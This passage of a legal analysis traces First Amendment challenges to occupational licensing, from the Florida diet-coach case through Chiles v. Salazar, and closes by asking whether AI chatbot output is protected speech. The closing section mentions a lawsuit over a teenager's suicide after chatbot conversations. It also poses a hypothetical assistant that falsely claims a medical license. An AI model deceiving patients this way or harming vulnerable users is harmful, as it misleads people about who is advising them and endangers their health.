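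In March 2017, a licensed dietitian saw Del Castillo's advertisement in a local magazine and complained to the Florida Department of Health. An investigator posing as a possible client named "Pat Smith" emailed Del Castillo to ask about her services, and she replied with a description and a health form. Based on that exchange, the department decided that she was probably breaking the law, ordered her to stop, and charged her a $500 fine plus $254.09 in investigation costs. It cited her for "providing individualized dietary advice in exchange for compensation" and did not claim that her advice had hurt anyone.

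Del Castillo paid, closed her business and sued. The Institute for Justice also represented her. She argued that the dietetics act, as the department applied it to her, was a content-based restriction on speech and so had to survive strict scrutiny.

The district court ruled for Florida in July 2019. Judge M. Casey Rodgers relied on *Locke v. Shore*, a 2011 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's license for commercial interior designers. Those designers also had to talk to clients, but the Eleventh Circuit treated the effect on speech as incidental to regulating their work. Rodgers thought the same was true of dietitians. The act left Del Castillo free to write a book, run a blog, teach a class or advise people without charge.

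Rodgers doubted that the First Amendment applied, but added that the act would survive rational-basis review because bad diet advice could foreseeably hurt people. The department's example was that a low-carbohydrate diet without extra folic acid raises the risk of birth defects. Florida didn't have to prove that unlicensed coaches had caused such harm, and it didn't matter that other states managed without requiring a license.

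The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in February 2022. It considered only whether *NIFLA* had overruled *Locke*, which rested on two grounds. The first was that a state may regulate an occupation even if doing so incidentally affects speech, and the second was White's personal nexus test. The judges agreed that the second was no longer valid after *NIFLA*. But a three-judge panel in that circuit must follow an earlier panel's decision unless the Supreme Court has rejected every ground for it, and the Court had endorsed the first ground in *NIFLA*.

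The panel applied the same reasoning to dietetics. It considered assessing a client's needs, researching nutrition and using the results of an assessment to be conduct rather than speech. Dietitians also have to question clients and tell them what to eat, but the panel considered any burden on those conversations incidental to regulating the conduct. Florida's 2020 amendment did not end the case, because Del Castillo also wanted to advise clients whom the amendment did not cover.

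The judges considered themselves bound by *Locke*, so the ruling does not show how they would have decided without that precedent. This makes it less persuasive to courts elsewhere, but it bound federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

### The therapists who won in the same court

Del Castillo's lawyers thought the decision contradicted one the Eleventh Circuit had made 15 months earlier. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), two licensed therapists challenged local ordinances that banned therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The local governments said they were regulating professional conduct, but the court concluded that they were regulating speech. It applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the therapists.

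In *Appellant's Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, Bargil, McNamara and Sherman (2022) asked the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case and compared Del Castillo, the coach, with the therapists. Like them, she only talked to clients. The therapists presumably assessed their clients before advising them, but that did not turn their advice into conduct. The ordinances covered treatments other than talk, but the court looked at what these therapists actually did. The lawyers argued that the same approach would have required strict scrutiny for Del Castillo, because Florida had punished her only for giving advice.

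The best answer to this argument is that the ordinances barred licensed therapists from pursuing certain goals with a client, while Florida's act required a license regardless of which diet a coach recommended. The ordinances therefore put the government on one side of a dispute about therapy, but the act did not favor one diet over another. The full Eleventh Circuit had drawn a similar line in 2017, when it struck down limits on doctors' questions about guns but distinguished *Locke* as a case about who needed a license.

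Bargil and his colleagues illustrated an awkward consequence of that distinction with an invented "All-Ice-Cream Diet." A licensed dietitian who recommended it would be engaging in protected speech, while an unlicensed coach who told the same client to eat more leafy greens would be engaging in conduct. The example exaggerates the dietitian's freedom, since a client could sue her for malpractice. But it is hard to see why a license should determine whether the same kind of advice is speech or conduct.

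The full court refused to rehear the case in April 2022, and Del Castillo asked the Supreme Court to hear it that August. Florida at first declined to respond, but the justices asked it to, according to Certpool's *Heather Kokesch Del Castillo v. Joseph A. Ladapo*. The state's lawyers then warned that her theory would let unlicensed people challenge the rules for doctors, lawyers and architects, as quoted in WUSF's *U.S. Supreme Court refuses to hear a Florida diet coach's First Amendment* (2022).

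The Court turned the case down on December 5 without giving reasons. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the dietitians' professional association, called this a victory for consumers in *Consumer Protection Upheld as U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Florida Licensure Case* (2022). But a refusal to hear a case is not a legal judgment on whether the lower court was right.

### How other appeals courts divided

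Other circuits had already read *NIFLA* differently. In a 2020 case about a Mississippi company that made maps without a surveyor's license, the Fifth Circuit held that licensing laws get no special exemption from the First Amendment. The Fourth Circuit struck down Charleston's license for tour guides the same year. The Ninth Circuit held that California was restricting speech when it limited whom a horseshoeing school could enroll. Bargil and his colleagues presented these rulings as the opposite of the Eleventh Circuit's. The rulings conflict with it on whether the First Amendment applies, but only the Fourth Circuit struck down a requirement. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits sent their cases back for lower courts to apply the right level of scrutiny.

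Tour guides are also a weak comparison for nutrition coaches because, as Rodgers pointed out, a guide gives nearly the same talk to every customer, while a coach adapts her advice to each client.

Five later decisions involved speech closer to individual advice or professional services. The table compares them with the two nutrition cases.

| Case | Who spoke | What the state regulated | Level of scrutiny | Result |
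|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooksey v. Futrell* (4th Cir. 2013) | Diabetic blogger | Dietetics | Not decided | Suit went ahead, then settled |
| *Del Castillo* (11th Cir. 2022) | Paid health coach | Dietetics | No heightened scrutiny | State won |
| *Brokamp v. James* (2d Cir. 2023) | Virginia counselor who wanted to see New Yorkers online | Mental health counseling | Intermediate | State won |
| *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (4th Cir. 2024) | Drone operator who wanted to sell aerial maps | Land surveying | Intermediate | State won |
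| *Hines v. Pardo* (5th Cir. 2024) | Veterinarian who advised pet owners online | Advice without a physical examination | Intermediate | Speaker won |
| *Upsolve v. James* (2d Cir. 2025) | Nonprofit that trained volunteers to advise people sued over debts | Practice of law | Intermediate | Nonprofit lost its preliminary injunction |
| *Richwine v. Matuszak* (7th Cir. 2025) | "Death doula" who helped families plan for a death | Funeral services | Intermediate | Speaker kept her preliminary injunction |

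In *Brokamp*, the Second Circuit accepted that a counselor's work is speech but held that New York's license requirement was content-neutral, because it depended on the purpose and circumstances of the conversation, not on what the counselor said. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the state's interest in protecting patients was enough to satisfy it. It used the same reasoning in *Upsolve*, where volunteers wanted to give free legal advice to people who might otherwise have had no help, and sent the case back for the district court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

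This approach revives much of White's test. The Second Circuit used the relationship between adviser and client to explain why the law was content-neutral, whereas White had suggested that individualized advice falls outside the First Amendment. The state therefore had an easier standard to meet, though still a harder one than rational-basis review.

In *360 Virtual Drone*, the Fourth Circuit put more weight on the setting and consequences of the speech. It treated speech as closer to professional conduct when it was private and had economic, legal or health consequences than when it was given in a traditional public place. The court therefore allowed North Carolina to require a surveyor's license for maps that customers might use to locate property lines. Under this approach, a paid meal plan for a sick client would probably count as professional conduct, while a talk at a public seminar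 would not.

The successful challengers won because the states had poor reasons for restricting them. Texas barred Ronald Hines, a veterinarian licensed in the state, from giving advice about animals he had not examined, even though some of his clients lived in places with no vet. The Fifth Circuit found that Texas had not shown a real harm that justified the rule. In *Richwine*, Indiana tried to stop a woman from discussing funeral plans with families, although she did not handle bodies and the families could lawfully make many of the arrangements themselves.

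The outcomes of Elizabeth Brokamp's lawsuits depended heavily on the court. The counselor lost in New York, but she also sued the District of Columbia, where a federal judge let the case proceed in March 2022. The Institute for Justice reports that she won it in June 2026.

The lawyers who bring these cases choose them carefully. Del Castillo only talked to her clients, and nobody had been misled or hurt, which made the constitutional question in her case unusually clear. A state would have much better facts if the speaker's advice had put a client in the hospital, so the speakers' victories may not extend to riskier advice.

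### Who may practice and what they may say

The states' strongest argument is that a license controls who may practice, not what anyone may say. A North Carolina dietitian and an unlicensed blogger may both publish their belief in a low-carbohydrate diet. They need a license only to take on clients, who may be sick and poorly placed to judge the advice. Governments have long licensed lawyers and psychotherapists on this basis, although much of their work is talk. If the First Amendment protected every adviser who used only words, a person with no training could charge cancer patients for treatment plans as long as he never touched them or sold them a drug.

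The advisers answer that they only give advice, and that Florida had nothing to regulate in Del Castillo's case except her conversations and emails. Her lawyers relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on giving "material support" to terrorist groups. The Supreme Court held that even a law aimed generally at conduct restricts speech when the act that triggers it "consists of communicating a message." Florida fined Del Castillo for advice on diet but would not have fined her for advice on exercise, so whether she broke the law depended on the subject of her speech.

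The advisers have the better argument on whether their advice is speech. The Eleventh Circuit treated assessment and research as conduct. But journalists and historians also assess facts and do research before they write, as the law professor Eugene Volokh observes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Licensing of Speaking Professions Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, and nobody thinks that this makes an article conduct.

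The state could still win, as the government did even under strict scrutiny in *Humanitarian Law Project* itself. Volokh suggests that courts could openly give states more power over advice to clients, since *NIFLA* left that possibility open. One reason to do so is that the client has sought out an expert, often pays for the advice, and hears a specific recommendation to act. Another is the long history of licensing professions that work through speech. This approach would preserve the useful part of White's test without treating a conversation as conduct.

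The advisers' complaints about exemptions are less convincing. Del Castillo's lawyers told the Supreme Court that she could have given the same advice legally if she had been selling supplements. Rodgers had already pointed out that the exemption for supplement sellers generally doesn't allow this. The lawyers had a better point about evidence. They reported that the department's own witnesses knew of no Floridian harmed by unlicensed diet advice, and that Florida never argued on appeal that its law could survive heightened scrutiny.

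Suppose that in 2025 an unlicensed human coach had sold a week's meal plan to the woman with diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease. In Florida, the 2020 exemption would not have covered the coach, because the woman was under a doctor's supervision, and the Eleventh Circuit's ruling would have defeated a free-speech defense. In a state with a similar law in the Second or Fourth Circuit, officials would probably have had to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. They could have offered much stronger evidence of harm than Florida had against Del Castillo, since too much potassium can stop the heart of someone with failing kidneys.

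## What Chiles v. Salazar changed

On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counselor who challenged her state's ban on a form of talk therapy. The Court held that a state cannot turn a conversation into conduct by calling it treatment. That undercuts much of the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning in the case of Heather Kokesch Del Castillo, a Florida health coach. But Chiles had a license, so the Court did not decide whether a state may require one before a person gives advice.

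### The counselor and the ban

Chiles has a master's degree in clinical mental health and counsels people about trauma, addiction, eating disorders and sexuality. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), she asks clients about their goals before working out how to help them. Some of her gay and transgender clients are content with who they are and want help with their families or social lives. Others want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at home in their bodies. Chiles prescribes no drugs and uses no physical methods.

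In 2019, Colorado banned licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" with minors. The ban covers any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behavior. It expressly allows counselors to offer acceptance and support to clients exploring their identity, and to assist clients undergoing gender transition. Anyone in the state may report a counselor to a regulatory board, which can impose a fine, probation or the loss of a license. Colorado said it passed the ban because of growing evidence that the therapy is associated with depression and suicide attempts.

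Chiles sued before the state had disciplined her. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical techniques and objected only to the law's effect on her conversations. The district court and the Tenth Circuit refused to block the law while the case went on. They treated talk therapy as professional conduct, applied rational-basis review and found that the law satisfied it.

### Why the Court treated the therapy as speech

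Colorado had described what Chiles did as "conduct," "treatment" and a "therapeutic modality." Justice Neil Gorsuch replied in the majority opinion that "the First Amendment is no word game." Chiles only spoke to her clients, and the state threatened to punish her for what she said to them.

Colorado also argued that its law mostly concerned conduct, since the law banned treatments such as electric shocks as well. Gorsuch answered that a court has to look at how a law applies in the case at hand, and he relied on two precedents. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace after he wore a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. People often disturb the peace by brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words, so the justices treated his prosecution as a punishment for speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the case on material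 support for terrorist groups, those facing prosecution included lawyers and doctors who wanted to give advice, such as how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the ban, as applied to them, depended on the content of that advice.

States may still burden speech incidentally when they regulate conduct, but the majority limited this rule to two situations. A state may restrict speech that is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons that have nothing to do with the message. For example, a town that bans outdoor fires can stop a protester from burning a flag, because the ban applies whether or not the fire carries a message.

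Colorado's law met neither test. A client who tries to change his own behavior or attractions breaks no law, and Colorado's lawyer conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. The law also allowed her to help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not to help him try to change it. This made the law viewpoint-based, a kind of speech regulation that governments must nearly always avoid.

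Formally, the justices held only that the lower courts had applied too weak a standard, and they sent the case back. But law professor Erwin Chemerinsky, in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, describes the decision as "essentially declaring unconstitutional" the ban on this kind of talk therapy. On May 27, the Tenth Circuit's *Order and Judgment* (2026) returned the case to the federal district court in Colorado for further proceedings.

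### Licensing, informed consent and malpractice

Colorado also argued that states have long been free to forbid "substandard care," even when a practitioner delivers it in words. *NIFLA* had left open an argument from tradition if a state could produce persuasive historical evidence. Colorado cited the history of medical licensing, informed-consent rules and malpractice suits. Gorsuch refused to merge the three into one broad exception and found that none resembled the ban.

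Informed-consent rules require a doctor to describe an operation and its risks before performing it. Without the patient's consent, the operation would be an assault, so the required speech is tied to a separate physical act. The doctor usually has to disclose only uncontroversial facts. Chiles performed no procedure, and Colorado wanted to stop her from speaking, not to make her disclose something.

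The comparison with licensing failed for two reasons. The first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976, and licensing laws serve a different purpose. Gorsuch wrote that they "have traditionally addressed what qualifications an individual must possess" before practicing, and that a state's interest in those qualifications does not automatically give it "a right to dictate a professional's point of view." Colorado's power to require suitable training therefore did not let it use counselors' licenses to decide which side they took in a debate about therapy.

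This passage helps states by describing licensing as a way to check people's training without restricting their opinions. But Gorsuch was explaining why Colorado's ban was unlike a licensing law. He did not say that every licensing law is constitutional when a state applies it to someone who only talks.

His demand for specific history could also hurt some licensing laws. Florida's dietetics act dates from 1988, so it is younger than the counseling licenses he considered too recent. Medical licensing has a much longer history. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, traced it back to 1639, and the Court approved it in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). She also cited a 1911 Colorado decision that counted suggesting or recommending a treatment as practicing medicine. That history has a gap, because many states abolished medical licensing in the mid-1800s. Still, a state that prosecutes someone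 for unlicensed medical advice can show a tradition of regulating such advice, which a dietetics board cannot do for its own field.

Gorsuch distinguished malpractice suits by what the plaintiff must prove, which includes a breach of the duty of care and an injury caused by that breach. These requirements leave "breathing room" for speech, because a counselor who gives unorthodox advice is not liable unless it harms someone. Colorado's ban allowed the state to punish Chiles without showing that any client was injured. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients consent to unorthodox care, but the ban did not.

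Like Colorado's ban, most practice acts can be enforced without proof that anyone was hurt. Florida fined Del Castillo without claiming that she had injured anyone, and Pennsylvania's medical board can get an injunction without proof of individual injury. An unlicensed coach can therefore argue that letting injured clients sue would be a less restrictive way to protect the public. A state would answer that screening people before they practice is meant to prevent injuries, while a lawsuit comes too late for a client whose kidneys have failed, and a coach with no insurance may be unable to pay. The Court had no reason to weigh these arguments because Chiles was already licensed.

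### Kagan's harder question

Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority opinion and wrote a concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. Kagan thought Colorado's law was a textbook case of viewpoint discrimination, and she would have said the same of a law that banned therapists from affirming a gay teenager's identity. A law that restricted speech by subject without favoring a side, she wrote, would raise "a different and more difficult question."

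Kagan reasoned that strict scrutiny exists to catch governments that suppress ideas they dislike. The Court has often been more lenient toward content-based laws that pose little danger of this. In 2024, for example, it declined to apply strict scrutiny to a viewpoint-neutral restriction on trademarks. Kagan thought similar health rules might deserve the same treatment, since medical care usually involves talking and rules about that talk generally refer to its subject. She left the question for a later case.

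A dietetics license fits Kagan's description well, because Florida would have required Del Castillo to hold one whatever diet she recommended. But the other six justices in the majority did not join the concurrence, and they could have decided the case without Kagan and Sotomayor. If Jackson sided with those two in a dispute over a neutral licensing law, the state would still need two more votes for lenient review.

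### Jackson's dissent and the laws she thinks are at risk

Jackson argued that the level of scrutiny should depend on what the state is trying to do. In her view, a state that aims to regulate treatment restricts a practitioner's words only incidentally, whether the treatment is surgery or conversation. She would have applied this rule to speech by a health professional to a patient, within the professional's expertise and for the purpose of care. Chiles could still have praised conversion therapy in an article or a lecture. Jackson quoted Justice White's 1985 opinion in *Lowe*, the origin of the personal nexus test, to support her point that states may regulate professions that involve speech. The majority did not cite that opinion.

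She also argued that medical regulation has to favor some views over others. A state may surely forbid a dietitian to tell a patient with anorexia to eat less, and nobody would object if it required doctors to discourage smoking. If favoring a view is enough to trigger the strictest review, she reasoned, many ordinary standards of care could be struck down.

Her examples came from rules that boards already enforce:

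- Georgia requires professionals to make reasonable efforts to promote a client's welfare, autonomy and best interests.
- Connecticut requires humane and dignified treatment, and Kansas forbids treating a patient cruelly.
- An Alaska board may discipline a provider for incompetence.
- Arizona requires counselors to write treatment plans with goals and methods.
- Kansas forbids practitioners to guarantee a cure or to claim a superiority they cannot substantiate.
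- Colorado forbids practitioners to exercise undue influence over clients.

Jackson feared that a therapist who harmed patients with words could now claim a constitutional right to continue. She wrote that "no one knows what will happen now," and thought even malpractice liability might be in doubt.

Kagan replied in a footnote that quite a few of these laws are viewpoint-neutral, so they fall within the question the Court left open. Jackson answered that they stop being neutral once a board applies them, because a board cannot decide that advice was against a client's best interests without deciding what the therapist should have said. Her argument is stronger than Kagan's where a board disciplines someone for bad advice. It is weaker against a bare license requirement, which a board can enforce without judging the advice. Her list includes no such requirement, since all the rules on it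 govern how practitioners treat clients.

Commentators disagree along similar lines. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that *Chiles* disrupts the professions' power to set norms for advice, which courts had long protected by calling advice part of "practice." Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the ruling to affect other laws on medical practice too. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* faults the majority for overlooking how many ways governments already regulate professionals' speech to protect clients. CLEAR's *Responses to Chiles v Salazar case*, a summary by an association of licensing regulators, reports concerns that boards could find it harder to discipline harmful practices and may face more lawsuits.

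NetChoice, a group that represents internet companies, takes the opposite view in *What the Supreme Court’s Decision in Chiles v. Salazar Means*. It thinks the Court only clarified existing doctrine. That fairly describes the result, since *Humanitarian Law Project* already treated professional advice as speech. But it understates the effect on the lower courts, several of which had applied rational-basis or intermediate scrutiny to laws like Colorado's. The ruling may also help practitioners whose politics differ greatly from Chiles's. The law professor Nancy Marcus, whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Marcus on Healthcare Speech After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), connects the decision to protections for speech about abortion and LGBTQ health care.

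### Whether a state can still require a license to give advice

States can argue that *Chiles* does not affect licensing requirements. Colorado had already found Chiles qualified when it restricted which opinions she could voice, whereas Florida required Del Castillo to have a license regardless of her opinions about food. On this reading, a rule that only licensees may give dietary or medical advice concerns qualifications, which Gorsuch described as the traditional subject of licensing.

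Unlicensed advisers can argue that the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning in *Del Castillo* no longer holds. That court treated assessing a client and researching nutrition as conduct, and the resulting advice as incidental to it. Chiles also assessed her clients, asking about their goals and devising methods to suit them, but the Supreme Court still concluded that "all Ms. Chiles does is speak."

Del Castillo's advice also fails both of the majority's tests for speech incident to conduct. Her clients broke no law by eating what she suggested, so the advice had no connection to a separate unlawful act. Her practice consisted of the advice, so unlicensed practice was not a separate act either, though Florida might argue that it was. Florida also applied its licensing law to her because of what she talked about. *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (QOSHE, April 2026), an opinion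 article, predicts serious problems for a set of little-known licensing statutes because speech does not become conduct when a state calls it a practice.

The advisers are probably right that Florida's act, as applied to Del Castillo, regulated speech, but the act could still be constitutional. A court would next have to choose a level of scrutiny, and *Chiles* settles that choice only for viewpoint-based laws. The majority repeated the general rule that content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which favors the advisers. The Second Circuit, however, has called license requirements for counseling and legal advice content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. In her concurrence, Kagan suggests that even a content-based rule might get lenient review if it is viewpoint-neutral.

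Chiles's license matters most here because Colorado used it to control her opinions, which made her case about viewpoint. An unlicensed coach can rarely claim viewpoint discrimination, because the license requirement applies whatever she recommends. But the requirement restricts more of her speech. Colorado stopped Chiles from pursuing one kind of goal with young clients, while Florida stopped Del Castillo from selling any individualized dietary advice.

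Colorado conceded that unlicensed people, such as life coaches, could give the disputed advice, so the justices never had to consider whether the state could have stopped them. The concession also helped Chiles show that her advice was not tied to anything unlawful. Florida could not make the same concession, because its act restricts unlicensed people.

Gorsuch's opinion does not suggest, however, that advice becomes conduct when the adviser has no license. He wrote that the First Amendment protects licensed professionals "much as" it protects everyone else, so he used the ordinary speaker's rights as the standard and asked whether professionals had fewer. Courts should weigh the state's interest in checking an adviser's training as a reason for letting it restrict her speech.

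Strict scrutiny could produce different results for diet and medicine. Florida would have to show that no rule less restrictive than licensing would protect the public. New York lets anyone plan a diet, so Florida would need evidence that this approach leaves patients worse off. A medical board would have an easier task because every state licenses medicine, so a challenger couldn't point to one that doesn't, and because bad advice about chest pain can kill someone within hours.

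*Del Castillo* still binds federal trial judges in the Eleventh Circuit unless they conclude that *Chiles* has overruled it. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether it has, because *Chiles* narrowed the rule on incidental burdens without abolishing it. But when Gorsuch explained why talk therapy is not conduct, he quoted *Otto*, the Eleventh Circuit decision that Del Castillo's lawyers had relied on.

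### Rulings and lawsuits since the decision

The Supreme Court soon declined a chance to apply *Chiles* to unlicensed people. Ryan Crownholm's company uses public map data to draw site plans, which customers use to plan events or apply for building permits. California's surveying board had cited the company for surveying without a license. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for California, comparing the state's power to stop unlicensed mapmakers with its power to ban a medical treatment that requires speech. The Ninth Circuit based that comparison on *Tingley v. Ferguson*, its 2022 decision upholding Washington State's ban on conversion therapy.

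The justices held Crownholm's petition for more than a year while they considered *Chiles*, then denied it on April 20. They refused to hear the North Carolina drone operator's case the same day, Suderman (2026) reported for the Institute for Justice. They also rejected Texas's petition against the veterinarian Ron Hines. His Fifth Circuit victory therefore stands, after what the Institute for Justice's *Victory! Texas Veterinarian’s First Amendment Rights Prevail* (2026) calls a 13-year battle.

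Crownholm's lawyers, Greenberg and Avelar (2026), tried again in *Petition for Rehearing*, asking the justices to send his case back to the Ninth Circuit for reconsideration. They argued that *Chiles* had rejected *Tingley*'s premise that talk therapy is conduct. They did not claim that Crownholm was sure to win, and acknowledged that California might offer evidence to justify its rule or argue for a different exception. On June 15, the justices denied rehearing to both Crownholm and the drone operator without giving reasons (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

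A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. Still, the Court regularly sends cases back when a new decision undermines the ruling below, and here it had two suitable cases and a specific request. Its refusal is weak evidence that most justices did not think *Chiles* had settled the law on unlicensed speakers. In California, which has a broad medical practice act, someone charged with unlicensed practice for giving advice can now argue that the Ninth Circuit's earlier decision in *Tingley* is no longer good law.

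Licensed doctors are making a related argument in California. In *Kory v. Bonta*, a federal district judge and the Ninth Circuit refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the state, and on April 20 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The doctors' lawyer wrote in *The Supreme Court Denied Cert in Kory v. Bonta* (2026) that *Chiles* had already given them what they needed from the Court.

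Lower courts have used *Chiles* mainly to help license holders. On July 2, the Eighth Circuit revived *Wyatt Bury, LLC v. City of Kansas City* (2026), a lawsuit by two Missouri counselors against local conversion-therapy bans much like Colorado's. The trial judge had dismissed most of their claims, relying heavily on the distinction between speech and conduct that the Supreme Court later rejected. The appeals court told the judge to reconsider but did not say who should win, and its opinion is unpublished.

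A Louisiana case extended *Chiles* to professional titles. The state had made it a crime for licensed counselors to describe their work with words such as "psychological," which it reserved for psychologists. In July, Judge John deGravelles of the federal court in Baton Rouge blocked the psychology board from enforcing that law against two counselors. The Pelican Institute's *Federal Court Halts Enforcement of Louisiana’s Ban on People Saying “Psychological”* (2026) announced the decision on July 31. According to the Center for Individual Rights, which also represented the counselors, deGravelles called the state's claim that "counselors counsel, whereas psychologists practice psychology" tautological. He also rejected the state's argument that "psychological" was inherently misleading when the counselors used it.

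That ruling makes title protection less secure than it looked, at least when a state reserves an ordinary word that truthfully describes an unlicensed person's work. It offers little help to a person who falsely claims to be a psychologist. Gorsuch listed fraud among the kinds of speech states have traditionally been able to punish.

Unlicensed speakers have also won cases, but some of their main victories came before *Chiles*. In 2025, the Third Circuit held that New Jersey probably regulated speech when it banned certain paid advice on claiming veterans' benefits. That October, a federal court in Minnesota ruled for Leda Mox, who teaches horse massage, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). Lauren Richwine, the Indiana "death doula," won what the Institute for Justice called a final victory in June 2026. None of these cases concerned advice about treating a disease.

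New challenges include a suit that teachers of equine body work filed against Wisconsin in April. On November 16, the Supreme Court turned down *Khatibi v. Yip*, a case about what California requires instructors to teach in doctors' continuing education courses. Justice Thomas (2026), joined by Justice Samuel Alito, objected that free-speech protections "do not give way simply because a State heavily regulates speech." Justice Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case. The Court needs four votes to take a case, and this one had three, so the Court may be receptive to a future petition about licensing.

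Anna Runkle, a California life coach who draws on her own recovery from childhood trauma, filed the new lawsuit closest to Del Castillo's. On June 3, she sued in federal court in Oakland over the state's attempts to prosecute her for talking to paying clients about mental health without a psychology license, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), which represents her. The foundation's case page, *Federal lawsuit challenges California’s psychology licensing law*, says that the state's definition of psychology expressly excludes only prescribing drugs, performing surgery and administering electroconvulsive therapy. Runkle argues that the license requirement violates the First Amendment and that the definition is too vague to distinguish a coach from a pastor or a friend. If she wins on vagueness alone, the court may never reach the question that *Chiles* left open. If it does, California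 will have to defend requiring a license for paid, personal advice given entirely in words.

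## Whether AI companies can use free speech and Section 230 as defenses

Anna Runkle's coaching is clearly speech. If a state accuses the maker of an AI assistant of unlicensed practice, the company must first show that the assistant's answers are speech before it can use a free speech defense. It might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The two defenses conflict, because a company that calls an answer its own speech can hardly attribute it to someone else.

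### Three ways to describe an assistant's answers

A company could argue that its model's answers are the company's own speech, because its staff shape them through training and standing instructions. If staff train the model to tell everyone with chest pain to go to an emergency room, they have taken a position on a medical question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court similarly described a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive.

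This argument weakens as the answers become more specific. Nobody at the company decided to tell the dizzy man that he is dehydrated, or even knew that he had asked. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar difficulty in her concurrence in *Moody*. She wrote that software that removes posts supporting a given position carries out a human choice. She was less sure that this is true when a company uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to identify them.

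The company could instead rely on its users' right to receive information. *AI & Freedom of Speech* discusses two papers from 2016 and 2017 in which the law professors Massaro and Norton defended AI speech largely on this ground. The Supreme Court has protected this right since at least 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1976, it ruled for consumers who wanted Virginia to let pharmacists advertise drug prices. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, a statement from a technology policy group, applies the same principle to chatbots.

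Opponents can argue that a language model is not a willing speaker, and the Supreme Court wrote in its 1976 opinion that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker." The company can answer that it willingly offers the service. But even if it wins that point, its users have no greater right to hear unlicensed advice than the clients of Heather Kokesch Del Castillo, the Florida health coach, did. Listeners' rights could at most put the company in the same position as an unlicensed human adviser.

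A state would prefer to describe the answers as a product's function. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* relies on a 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots. On that view, a model joins words by probability without intending to communicate anything, so its output is not speech. The state could then regulate a wrong answer much as it regulates a faulty thermometer.

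If the First Amendment did not protect chatbot outputs, governments would have a great deal of power over what chatbots say. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that governments could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. A state could also forbid chatbots to mention abortion pills. Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, and the danger of such orders is a good reason to agree.

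However, free-speech protection would not make every answer lawful. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim over a chatbot's harmful falsehoods. Fraud is another traditional exception, so a company would have a weak free-speech defense if its assistant deceived patients by claiming to hold a medical license.

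*Chiles* held that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by relabeling it. NetChoice argues that the decision also defeats attempts to give AI output less protection. But nobody doubted that Kaley Chiles was speaking, so the decision helps an AI company only after a court has accepted that its assistant's output is speech.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first court to face that question did not answer it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbots, along with its founders and Google. The company asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim.

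On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted part of that argument. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of its young male customers. But the users had a right to receive the output only if it was speech, and at that stage Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was.

Conway's reasons were fairly narrow. The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them alike. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway wanted to know how words strung together by a language model did the same, and she thought Barrett's doubts about AI were more relevant to the case. A company with a fuller explanation could get a different result, even from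 Conway.

Conway also ruled that the app was a product under Florida law to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks. She did not extend that ruling to the ideas expressed in the conversations. The distinction would help a company accused of unlicensed practice, because a medical board would usually object to the advice itself.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling unfortunate. The free-speech group FIRE criticized Conway's First Amendment analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and filed a brief supporting an immediate appeal. Defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal until a case ends. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with several families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).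 The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

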